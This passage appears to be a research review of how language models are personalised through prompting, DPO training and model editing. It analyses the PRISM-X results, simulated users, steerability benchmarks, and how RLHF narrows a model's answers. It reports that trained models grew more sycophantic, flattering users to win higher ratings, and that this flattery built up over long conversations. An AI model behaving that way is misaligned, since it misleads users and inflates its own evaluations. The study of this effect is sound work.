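The pooled model may also have had an unusual advantage because the participants had supplied part of its training data. If they brought up similar topics two years later, the model was already partly adapted to them. The researchers suggest this as one reason for the small gap. A test on people who contributed no training data would show how much of the pooled model's gain comes from tastes that most people share.

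### How much of the lead is length?

Every system message asked for answers of around 50 words, or roughly 300 characters of English. The prompted models' first answers averaged 262 characters, the generic model's 306 and the trained models' 355, so the trained models tended to exceed the requested length.

Participants favoured longer first answers, with each additional 100 characters multiplying the odds of being chosen by 1.57. The trained models' answers were 93 characters longer than the prompted models', so length alone would give them odds of 1.57^0.93, or about 1.5 to 1. The personalised model's observed odds against the prompted one were about 1.8 to 1. Between the prompted and generic models, the odds expected from length alone were 0.82, and the observed odds were 0.80.

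The researchers also repeated their main regressions with length as an extra variable. The odds and ratings below are all relative to the generic model.

| Model | First choice: odds, then with length controlled | Top rank: odds, then with length controlled | Rating, then with length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | +5.8 → +3.3 |
| Pooled | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.60 → 1.19 | +4.3 → +2.5 |
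| Prompted | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 1.00 | −3.6 → −2.0 |

With length controlled, the prompted model does about as well as the generic one on first choices and top ranks, but its ratings are still two points lower, a statistically significant difference. The personalised model still has a significant lead on all three measures, though its lead on first choices is barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.29.

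The researchers take this remaining lead as a sign that the vectors capture individual preferences beyond a liking for longer text. The first choices give this reading some support, since the pooled model's lead disappears there. The rankings don't support it, because the pooled and personalised models have exactly the same advantage once length is controlled.

Correcting for length may remove too much from the rankings and ratings, which people gave after whole conversations. People write more to a model they enjoy, and it writes more back, so some of the extra length could be a result of their preference rather than a cause of it. First answers don't have this problem, but nobody assigned their lengths at random, and a longer answer may contain more useful content.

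A cleaner test would be to ask the prompted model for around 65 words, so that its answers matched the trained models' in length. This would require changing only one number in the system message. The result also applies only to very short answers, since someone who prefers 60 words to 45 may not prefer 600 to 450.

### Why the description didn't help

The researchers conclude that adding user information to the system message "actively hurt" how well the answers matched people's preferences, but their breakdown by model size suggests otherwise. Participants rated the prompted 70B model 6.0 points below the prompted 8B model. If each size appeared in half of the prompted conversations, the prompted 8B model was about 0.6 points below the generic 8B model, and the prompted 70B model was about 6.6 points below it.

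On that estimate, nearly all of the rating penalty comes from the 70B model. The experiment had no generic 70B model, so we can't tell whether the description lowered its ratings or whether participants would have disliked its answers anyway. The description made hardly any difference in the only like-for-like comparison, which was between the 8B model with and without one.

The same breakdown casts doubt on part of the comparison between input length and ratings. The personalised model's ten vectors take up as much input as ten tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. The demographic prompt averaged 175 tokens and the longer description 581, about 17 and 58 times as much. The paper gives average ratings of 65 for the personalised model, 59 for the longer description and 52 for the demographic one. But in its regression, the two kinds of description differ by less than one point,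 while the two model sizes differ by six. The 59 and 52 look more like the averages for the 8B and 70B models. The longer description therefore probably did not improve ratings here, though no prompted version came close to 65 either.

Oddly, a model nearly nine times as large did worse. Two minutes of small talk and opinion, divided among four models that each write about 50 words at a time, leave little room for a stronger model's extra ability to matter. It is therefore risky to assume that a frontier model would have won just by being more capable. It might still have made better use of the description, but PRISM-X had no frontier model in the prompted arm. The researchers say that their prompted models were not competitive with the frontier and that they had not optimised the prompts.

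The descriptions also contained little that would help a model tailor its answers. The paper prints one in full, for a retired man in his late fifties or early sixties. His own text in the system message is about the value of teamwork and contains no instructions on how to answer him. According to GPT-4o's summary, he likes factual, neutral, well-structured answers and tends to reject verbose ones, but this is true of many people.

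Some of that summary may not have come from him. The instructions to GPT-4o included a sample portrait of a "mature male" who values collaborative principles, clarity and factuality, and his summary reads much like it. Perhaps the researchers based the sample on him. If they didn't, the sample may have made other participants' summaries resemble it too.

A model that follows this description will write briefly, and brief answers did badly in the experiment, so the prompted model may have lost some contests because it did what the description asked. It is hard to say whether success should mean following the description or being picked by the user. A user who asks for concise answers and then picks the longer one may have changed his mind on seeing the answers, or may have judged too quickly to notice that the extra words added little.

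The age of the descriptions is a less likely explanation. When participants saw what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Just under half then edited it, mostly lightly.

Participants also liked the idea of giving instructions. They rated six ways of personalising a model on usefulness, comfort and how much control each left them. Written instructions scored highest, at about 76 out of 100, followed by learning from their ratings, as the trained models did, at about 73. Chat history scored 64, demographics 61, psychological characteristics 50, and physical reactions, such as facial expressions, 36. So the prompted arm partly relied on the method people found most acceptable, but it often had only their demographics to use.

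The experiment compares a trained model that gets no description of the participant with a model that is only prompted with one. Testing the pooled model with each participant's own instructions in its system message would have been more informative about the choice between training and prompting. If people preferred this combination to the pooled model alone, training and written profiles would each be adding something.

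### Flattery as a side effect

The researchers had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, unearned praise and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant concrete, tailored content, and opinionatedness meant taking clear positions.

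Training raised the first three traits and slightly lowered the last. A separate regression estimated how many rating points were associated with each trait, holding the other traits and length constant. Multiplying each trait's change by its associated points gives a rough idea of how much it contributed to the trained models' lead.

| Trait | Change with training | Rating points per unit | Contribution to the lead |
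|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length of conversation, in hundreds of characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 |

The two trained models together lead the generic and prompted models by about 6.9 points, and these contributions add up to about 6.0. Roughly a quarter of the lead, 1.8 points, is associated with flattery and friendliness. The largest part is associated with specific answers, which most users would consider a real improvement.

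This calculation treats correlations as causes, so the shares are only approximate. GPT-5.4 gave consistent scores when it marked the same conversations again, but people might not call the same answers sycophantic. The sycophancy scores were also low. The personalised model had the highest average, at 3.1 out of 10.

People give slightly higher marks to answers that agree with them, DPO makes such answers more likely, and people then rate the trained model higher for giving them. A developer who used only these ratings would mistake the extra flattery for better personalisation.

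The harm to the user may show up later. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language article, describes a Stanford study of this, published in *Science* in March 2026. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right, less willing to apologise or make up, more trusting of that AI and more eager to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. PRISM-X did not measure such effects, and an increase of half a point on a ten-point scale may be much too small to produce them.

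Prompting has a similar side effect. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine frontier models information about the user and tested them on advice, moral judgements and debates. The information made the models more emotionally supportive, but its effect on their independence of view depended on the role they were playing. In PRISM-X, however, the prompted models had the lowest sycophancy scores of all, so describing the user to a model doesn't always make it more flattering. A fair comparison of training and prompting should measure sycophancy in both, because it can win votes for either.

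### Could simulated users have replaced the participants?

Recruiting 530 people again after two years is expensive, and many studies of personalisation use a language model to play the user instead. The researchers tested this substitute by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-description and written preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In another, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

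The simulations did well on the overall result. Model strengths estimated from the simulated rankings correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 in the reading version and 0.98 in the conversation version. But these correlations rest on only four models, and they can be high even when the order is wrong. The reading version, for example, put the pooled model above the personalised one. In a third version, where GPT-4o started from the participant's real opening message, the correlation was still 0.95, but the prompted model came out ahead of the generic one. An experimenter relying on that version would have concluded that the description helped.

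The simulations did poorly for individual participants. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. For two rankings of four models, they counted the pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, subtracted the number put in opposite orders, and divided the result by six, the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

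| Comparison with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after reading the conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The third row gives a realistic upper limit, since people's own ratings and rankings of the same four conversations often disagreed. GPT-4o was well below that limit even when given the real conversations.

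The overall order survived partly because many of the individual errors cancelled out. GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever model came first, ranking it best 44.9% of the time after its own conversations, compared with only 7.2% for the last model. People mildly preferred the last model, ranking it best 28.6% of the time. Because the researchers randomised the order, GPT-4o's bias averaged out in the totals, but it still distorted the rankings for individual people.

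GPT-4o also rewarded length, specificity and sycophancy about as much as people did. A simulator can therefore identify the most popular model with little information about any particular user. That is enough to choose one model for everybody, but personalisation depends on the differences between users. The agreement also doesn't protect against biases that people and the simulator share, so a model that writes longer or more flattering responses will score better with both.

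The conversations simulated with GPT-4o were quite unlike the real ones. They tended to cover standard policy debates, such as universal basic income, while some participants wanted to talk about abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent news. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 scored the naturalness of people's messages at 7.3 and that of the simulated messages at 2.3. The simulated users also repeated details from their profiles far more often and praised the assistant more. A test that uses them is unusually easy for a prompted model, because the user keeps repeating information already in the system message.

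The models being tested also behaved differently with simulated users, giving more specific, opinionated and sycophantic answers. In longer conversations between people and the two trained models, sycophancy built up, as each side tended to become more sycophantic after the other did. With simulated users, the models became slightly less sycophantic after the user became more so. A developer who tested only on simulated users could therefore miss this build-up. GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026, and researchers have since trained simulators on real people's behaviour. The PRISM-X rankings would be a good test of whether those simulators can predict what a particular person will choose.

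## How well current frontier models steer by prompting alone

In 2024, Miehling and colleagues built a benchmark of how far a system message can move a model, covering 32 traits such as agreeableness and political leanings. For each trait, they put one or more statements in the system message as principles to follow, such as a liking for arguments. They then asked the model whether it would say other things related to the same trait. The yes and no answers place the model on a scale between two extremes, and its steerability index is the share of that scale it moves from its default. With a single statement, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative one, while IBM's Granite 7B averaged 0.05 and 0.16. They concluded that many models could be steered only to a limited extent, and further in one direction than the other.

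Some of the lopsidedness comes from the models' defaults, because a model that starts near one extreme has little room to move further that way. Adding the two indices removes this effect, since the sum is the gap between the model's behaviour when steered up and when steered down. For Llama 3 8B the sum is 0.78, so a single sentence in each direction covered more than three-quarters of the scale. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* also reports this sum for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, where it ranges from 0.60 to 0.82 with one statement and from 0.85 to 0.93 with five.

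So even small models respond well to a prompt when the questions are simple and concern one trait. But yes-or-no questions mainly measure direction (whether the answer moves the right way). A person with a value profile also cares about degree (whether it moves as far as asked), side effects (whether other traits move too) and persistence (whether the change lasts through a long conversation). Prompting does much better on direction than on the other three.

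### Direction

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on dilemmas that set two of Schwartz's values against each other. In one dilemma, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. Each model answered once neutrally, once as someone on one side, such as a security official, and once as someone on the other, such as a civil-rights activist. GPT-4o then scored how strongly each answer expressed the value in question, from 1 to 6.

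If prompting works, the score should be highest for the persona who favours the value, lower for the neutral answer and lowest for the persona who opposes the value. The scores followed that order for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, with four ties and three small reversals. Random scores would follow it about 17 times. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the order for all ten values, and GPT-5.2 did so for nine, with a tie on the tenth. On average, the scores for the two opposing personas were 2.46 points apart.

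In a second test, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were prompted to act as someone whose whole outlook follows one supreme principle. The value named as that principle ranked first in all 20 cases, even though GPT-5.2 had ranked power ninth and hedonism tenth by default.

Both tests are easy. A model speaking for the security official only has to argue one side, and a profile with a single principle is simpler than any real person's. Still, a model that kept its default behavior would have failed both.

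Political personas produce a similar result. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, May 2026) tested seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model was given 12 personas as system messages, from moderate to extreme, and answered a 70-item questionnaire ten times for each persona. The choice of persona explains about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explains less than 3% of either.

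The first two figures are less impressive than they look, because they depend on how extreme the personas are. Suppose two models always differ by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The persona explains over 98% of the variance if one persona puts the answers around 10 and the other around 90, but only half if they put them around 45 and 55. Bućan and colleagues wrote their personas to span the political range, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the high share. They also cite an audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions, in which the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance.

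How much variance the persona explains also depends on how researchers calculate the scores. In Bućan and colleagues' analysis, the persona, the model and their interaction explain about 99% of the variance, so the scores must be totals for the whole questionnaire, in which differences between questions average out. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) keeps those differences in, and the assigned persona explains 21 to 25% of the variance for three of the five models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) sums up the May result as "the persona, not the model, determines the answer", which is too strong as a general rule.

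The low share for the choice of model is more informative, because it would have been larger if some models had refused to play the personas or had barely moved. Every persona type moved the models in the expected direction. In a follow-up test that explicitly allowed refusals, only 1.19% of responses were refusals.

Prompting alone seems enough to move the leading models of 2026 in the intended direction, as long as the system message plainly names the value or viewpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest OpenAI model in these tests, so later releases still need testing. Imam's November study covers newer models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, but only tests how well they predict survey answers.

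### Degree

A user may want an assistant to give tradition a little more weight without making it a traditionalist. In *VALUEFLOW* (February 2026), Kim, Hyeon and colleagues tested this kind of control by asking ten models to answer 500 prompts as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value. The 32 values included moral foundations, rights and duties as well as Schwartz's values.

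Scoring the strength of a value is hard for a model judge. When several judges rated the same texts from −10 to 10, the sign of the rating flipped 48% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore had the judge rank each answer among five texts of known strength, repeated this three times with different texts, and calculated a score from the rankings. In their tests, ranking reduced the sign flips to 29%, which is still high.

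The ten models fell into three groups:

- Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and GLM-4 32B moved furthest, both toward and away from a value.
- GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 3.1 moved clearly toward a value but only moderately away from it.
- Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 moved little, especially when told to reject a value. Even under a strong instruction to reject benevolence, they stayed close to their defaults.

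The judge was Gemma 3 27B, which is also in the first group, so its place there is less certain than the other models'. The levels are relative, so the study can show whether "strongly" moves a model further than "slightly", but not whether "slightly" produces what a particular user means by the word.

Claude Sonnet 4's poor result is compatible with Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score in the September study, even apart from the difference in versions. The September study only required the three answers to be in the right order, so a model could pass with small shifts between them. It also asked for arguments in favour of a competing value, which is easier to reconcile with an assistant's training than an outright rejection of kindness.

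How far a prompt moves a model also depends on the value. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Prompting for more hedonism raised it, but prompting for less barely lowered it. Security was so prominent by default that it had little room to rise.

Stronger wording doesn't always produce a stronger effect. Bućan and colleagues wrote each persona at three strengths, and five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the radical left persona than under the next milder one. The models also differed in how far they moved from their defaults, with averages across all personas of 33 points for Kimi K2, 31 for GPT-5, 29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24 for DeepSeek V3.1.

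Bućan and colleagues attribute much of the difference between political directions to the models' defaults, as with Miehling and colleagues' benchmark, but defaults don't seem to explain all of it. On the scale from authority (0) to liberty (100), the models started at about 56 on average. The extreme authoritarian persona lowered their score by 50 points, or 89% of the available distance, while the extreme libertarian persona raised it by 29 points, or 67%. These percentages are only a rough guide to how well the models obeyed, because a persona may not call for the most extreme answer to every question.

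Real people's profiles are a harder test because they contain many values with small differences between them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the order of values in a person's profile with the order in which the answers expressed them. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 0.064 |
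| Demographic facts | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 0.214 |
| Short prompt with the relevant values | 0.372 | 0.354 |
| Adapters only | 0.377 | not tested |
| Adapters and short prompt | 0.522 | not tested |

On Llama, the short prompt did as well as the trained adapters, but combining the two was clearly better than either alone. So prompting left room for improvement, at least on an 8B model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model, matched the profiles no better than Llama did. But it is one of Google's cheaper models, and nobody has published these figures for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol.

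The change was also hard for readers to see. When 51 people rated answers written with and without the short prompt, their ratings of the targeted values were only 0.19 points higher with the prompt, on a six-point scale. Users who put power, status or achievement first got the worst match under every method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that these priorities conflict with the models' cautious, prosocial defaults.

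Prompting can therefore make a value more or less prominent, but it can't yet reliably control exactly how prominent it is. Prompting may be enough for someone who only wants shorter answers or more weight on family.

### Requests far from the assistant's habits

*Steer Model beyond Assistant*, published in January 2026, makes the main argument that prompting fails. It holds that training gives models a strong habit of being articulate and helpful that overrides a system message asking for something very different. When the researchers told models to write like people aged 6, 12, 18 or 25, the text missed the target reading level by an average of 1.7 to 3.4 school grades, depending on the model. They also told models to stick to one specialist role, such as medical assistant, and refuse everything else, but Llama 3.1 8B refused only 18% of off-topic requests.

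The most striking evidence comes from grade-school maths problems, which the models answered while playing a strong or a weak student. The last two columns show the results when the researchers amplified the system message.

| Model | Strong student | Weak student | Strong student, amplified | Weak student, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.0% | 88.0% | 89.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 31.5% |
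| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.0% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 43.0% | 75.5% | 12.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 89.0% | 19.0% | 88.0% | 13.0% |

With ordinary prompting, the Qwen models barely distinguished between the two students, but Olmo 3.1, the newest of the five models, played the weak student convincingly. Olmo 3.1 is about the same size as the largest Qwen model, so size doesn't explain the difference. The problem is evidently not common to all assistants, but the study tested no frontier models.

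To amplify a system message, the researchers ran the model with that message and again with a default one. Each run gives every possible next token a score, and they combined the two:

adjusted score = s + α (s − d)

Here s is the score with the requested system message, d is the score with the default one, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 0 the model responds to the requested message as usual, and the table uses α = 1. If a token scores 2 under the weak-student message and 3 under the default, its adjusted score is 2 + (2 − 3) = 1, so the model becomes less likely to choose it.

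This method involves no training, so the Qwen models must already have been able to imitate a weak student, even though the system message alone didn't get them to do it. A model that fails when prompted therefore doesn't necessarily need dedicated steerability training. But amplification requires access to the token scores, which users of closed models often lack, and it can make a model accept fewer on-topic requests. Llama's acceptance of these requests fell from 98.9% to 72.5% at α = 1, although the paper describes acceptance as stable or even rising.

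*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, August 2026) compared six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. All six reliably adopted a requested format. They differed more when an instruction conflicted with values from their training, with some complying and others objecting or refusing. A value profile about tone, length or detail should therefore work with any of them, but the models may respond quite differently to one that asks for callous advice.

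### A prompted frontier model against an edited small one

*PERSONAEDIT* (Huang, Chen and Yen, August 2026) compares prompted GPT-5.4 with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, modified by a technique called model editing. The researchers used the survey answers of 30 people from OpinionQA. For each person, they changed selected weights in a copy of Llama so that it would give that person's answers to 200 questions. They then tested how often each model chose the same option as the person on about 700 other questions.

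| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, edited | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 44.7% | 43.9% | 37.6% |
| Demographics and three similar past answers | 44.6% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 51.5% |

In the first row, the edited model has 200 of the person's answers in its weights, while GPT-5.4 has no information about the person, so the edited model's 7-point lead is not evidence about steering. GPT-5.4's 37.6% only measures how often its default answers happen to match these 30 people's. It doesn't measure ability either, since the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scores higher in that row.

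The second row is a fairer test, and in it GPT-5.4 scores 4.5 points higher than the edited Llama. With the same information in the prompt, editing adds 2.4 points to Llama's accuracy, while switching from Llama to GPT-5.4 adds 6.9, so someone who can use either model gains more by switching. The experiment can't show whether editing would also help GPT-5.4, because its weights aren't public.

GPT-5.4 could probably have done even better with more examples. Its prompt included only three past answers with each question, but could easily have held all 200 that were used to edit the other model's weights.

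Editing also seems to teach the model specific answers more than general attitudes. In a separate experiment with ten people, Huang and colleagues edited 120 answers on a single topic into the model. Accuracy on those questions rose by 49.6 points. Accuracy on other questions about the topic rose by only 1.6 points on average, and it fell for four of the ten people.

Prompting can make a model's answers match a person's more often without bringing them closer on average. Many survey questions have ordered options, such as "worry a lot", "worry a little" and "do not worry". On these questions, the full prompt raised unedited Llama's accuracy from 35.5% to 42.5%, but the average distance between its answer and the person's, counted in steps along the scale, rose slightly, from 1.07 to 1.11. The prompted model's wrong answers must therefore have been further off on average. Editing alone raised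 accuracy by about as much and left the distance at 1.07. The paper doesn't give these distances for GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether a frontier model has the same problem.

Other comparisons on survey questions have mixed results. Kim and colleagues built value profiles for demographic groups and put them in the prompts of three open models. Prompts with these profiles predicted the groups' most common answers 2.3 to 4.5 points better than prompts that only named the group. They also beat Modular Pluralism, which uses separately trained models, by 11 to 20 points. However, Modular Pluralism was a weak baseline, since it did worse than just naming the group.

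By contrast, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) argue in *VISTA* that models struggle to act on a profile in the prompt. Their system learns to convert a person's survey answers into adjustments to a model's internal signals. Given the same evidence about the person, it matched or beat putting a profile in the prompt on three datasets. It needs access to the model's internals, so people outside OpenAI can't try it on GPT-5.4.

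### Side effects

When a prompt changes one trait in a model, traits that often accompany it in people tend to change too. Bućan and colleagues found that economic personas also shifted answers on social questions, and social personas shifted answers on economic ones. Answers clustered around the progressive left and the traditional right. Few combined left-wing economics with traditional social views, or right-wing economics with progressive ones, even in pilot tests that explicitly asked for these combinations. A churchgoing trade unionist who favours both redistribution and traditional family life might therefore get an assistant that reflects only one of those views.

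Kim and colleagues found related problems when they gave a model five values at once, each with its own strength. The value with the highest setting dominated. Values the model was supposed to reject usually became weaker without turning negative. In one case, the prompt asked for a little more conformity and a lot of universalism, but conformity went down. Pairs of similar values were easier to combine, and their effects roughly added up.

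Parts of a prompt unrelated to a profile can also change the values in an answer. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told models that any delay would cause a systemic failure and that they must choose one side. All ten models then gave more weight to security and less to pleasure. Their test did not include a user's value profile, but an urgent message could plausibly have the same effect on a model given one.

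Even so, prompting seems to have milder side effects than the alternatives. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, readers saw almost no change in values that the short prompt hadn't targeted. On a five-point scale, they rated the logic of the answers at 4.10 without a profile, 4.04 with the short prompt and 3.88 when the researchers added adapters. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares prompting with several methods of activation steering on two small Gemma 2 models. None was clearly better than prompting when eleven kinds of side effect were weighed against the intended change.

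Tailoring an answer to one person may also make it worse in general. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much the average user would value answers steered to 100 individual profiles. GPT-4.1's steered answers were worth 0.02 logits more than its ordinary ones, which is practically no difference. Qwen3 235B's were worth 0.23 logits less, so the average user would prefer the steered answer about 44% of the time.

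Steering can help the intended user a great deal, but only with the right model. The same study estimated the gain from picking the best of six models for each user and request, compared with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary answer. The gain was 0.60 logits when picking among the models' ordinary answers and 1.5 logits when picking among their steered answers. Both figures are optimistic because the choice relies on the study's own estimates of each user's tastes, which a real product would have to guess.

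Prompting looks sufficient for common profiles and for requests about one or two compatible values. It looks weakest for people whose values don't fit a familiar pattern, and average scores can hide this weakness.

### Persistence

The main experiments above give the model its instructions once and then score a single answer, so they don't show whether a profile still works after fifty messages. Huang and colleagues argue for editing the weights instead partly because a prompted model may forget its persona over a long interaction, but they don't measure this risk. Bućan and colleagues leave drift within a conversation for later work, but note that even frontier models don't reliably keep track of a user's preferences in existing benchmarks.

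*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* gives some indirect evidence. The researchers assigned political personas to five models, and users then revealed their identity or opinion. The persona strongly influenced a model's position, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user could shift that position. Giving a model a firm position in the system message therefore did not make that position much harder to shift.

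Often this will do little harm, because the profile is the user's own and agrees with what they say in conversation. The danger is greater when a profile asks the model to push back. Suppose someone asks for blunt criticism in their profile and then spends an hour enthusiastically defending a business plan. The conversation now pulls the model toward agreement, against the person's written wishes. In PRISM-X, sycophancy built up over real conversations with the trained models, so training does not guarantee that a model will avoid this either.

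It is too early to say whether prompting alone can keep a model following a value profile throughout a long conversation. An experimenter could test this by asking the same question at the start of a conversation, after 20 and 50 turns on other subjects, and again after the user has argued against the profile. Running the trained and prompted models through the same conversations would show whether training makes a model follow its profile for longer.

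## What ordinary assistant training removes and dedicated training restores

Ordinary assistant training may make a model harder to steer. It rewards the answers that most people prefer, which could weaken the model's ability to give other answers, even when they would fit a user's profile better. Every new assistant, however capable, would then need some dedicated training to restore that ability. Better general assistants may eventually close the gaps that prompting still leaves, but this possible loss of steerability is the main reason to doubt it.

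### How a slight preference becomes a near-certainty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices how to score answers, and the assistant then learns to write answers that score well. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a request x, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, π is the model in training and π₀ is the original. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the new model's answers, so it grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model, and its β plays the same role.

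At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That is only possible if r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) has the same value for every answer, which gives

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this result as the original model tilted exponentially by the reward.

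Suppose people ask an assistant how to prepare for a trip. The original model recommends a detailed plan half the time and a flexible one the other half. The reward model scores detailed plans 0.1 higher. Training multiplies the odds of a detailed plan by exp(0.1 / β).

| Penalty β | Share of answers recommending a detailed plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% |
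| 0.01 | 99.995% |

The reward gap is the same in every row, so lowering the penalty is enough to turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. Even if only 10% of the original answers had recommended a detailed plan, the share would reach 94% at β = 0.02.

The flexible plan never disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with any positive penalty, every answer the original model could give keeps some probability. But a probability of one in 20,000 is too small to help a traveller. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising the reward pulls the model toward one answer, and the penalty only limits that pull. Real training may narrow the answers more than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't reach the ideal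 distribution and the penalty is weak, training with right-or-wrong rewards tends toward a handful of correct outputs.

The formula applies to each request separately, so it explains why the model's default answers narrow but doesn't show that the model becomes harder to steer. If x includes a profile with the line "I like to keep my plans open", a sensible reward model should score the flexible plan higher, and the same pressure will then make the model follow the profile almost every time. Steerability suffers only if training on requests without a profile also changes how the model responds to requests with one. That can happen because the same weights produce both answers, but we need experiments to find out whether it does.

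### Losing the other side of a question

Dierking and colleagues ran that experiment in an October 2026 study. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that represent opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism, and another from comfort with uncertainty to a wish for structure (as in the trip example). For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, using 219 to 254 questions that mentioned no perspective. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

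They then tested each copy on new questions in three ways. They checked which side it chose without a profile, and whether it obeyed both times when told to follow one side and then the other. They also checked whether it could identify the answer that matched a stated principle, for both sides, without having to adopt the principle, an ability the researchers call recognition. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 with SFT.

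| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Follows both instructions | Recognises both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After training toward one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition only | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The first figure is 50% by construction, because there is one copy for each side. The collapse is still remarkable for so little data, especially since the steering instruction told the model to follow the principle "without exception" and said that any other answer would be wrong. The loss also spread to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. On these, the trained models followed both instructions about 1% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same general pattern.

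A model can fail to follow an instruction because it doesn't recognize which answer fits, or because it recognizes the fitting answer but gives the other one. Dierking and colleagues find that most steering failures came with a recognition failure on the same question, and that the second kind of failure accounted for only a small share. They then trained the collapsed models further on recognition questions alone. Steerability came back to 95%, although this training included no instructions to adopt a view. The default mostly stayed where the first round of training had put it.

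This result is useful to developers because it suggests that a model can keep a firm default and still serve people who want something else. The models may not have lost any understanding, though. A model that guessed would match both answers correctly about 25% of the time, while one that always picked the trained side would score zero. The trained models scored 11%, worse than guessing, so they were probably choosing the trained side out of habit even when asked only which answer fitted a principle. Recognition training may have worked by breaking that habit. The recognition and steering questions are also worded alike, and the researchers accept that this may explain part of the recovery.

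The models' written answers support the same conclusion. A judge rated them from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. When told to argue against its training, Llama 3.1 scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 afterwards. This is a clear drop, but the model still argued for the requested side. At one point late in training, its average score was 4.89, still on the requested side, while it followed both instructions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. Someone who used only the multiple-choice test would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the opposing view.

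A smaller version of the experiment, on 719 political survey questions, also weakens the case for a link between recognition and steering. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. After training toward one group, recognition rose from 13% to 33%, while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Even before training, the model followed both instructions on far more questions than it recognised, so recognition as measured here can't be necessary for following an instruction. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

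### What makes the loss larger or smaller

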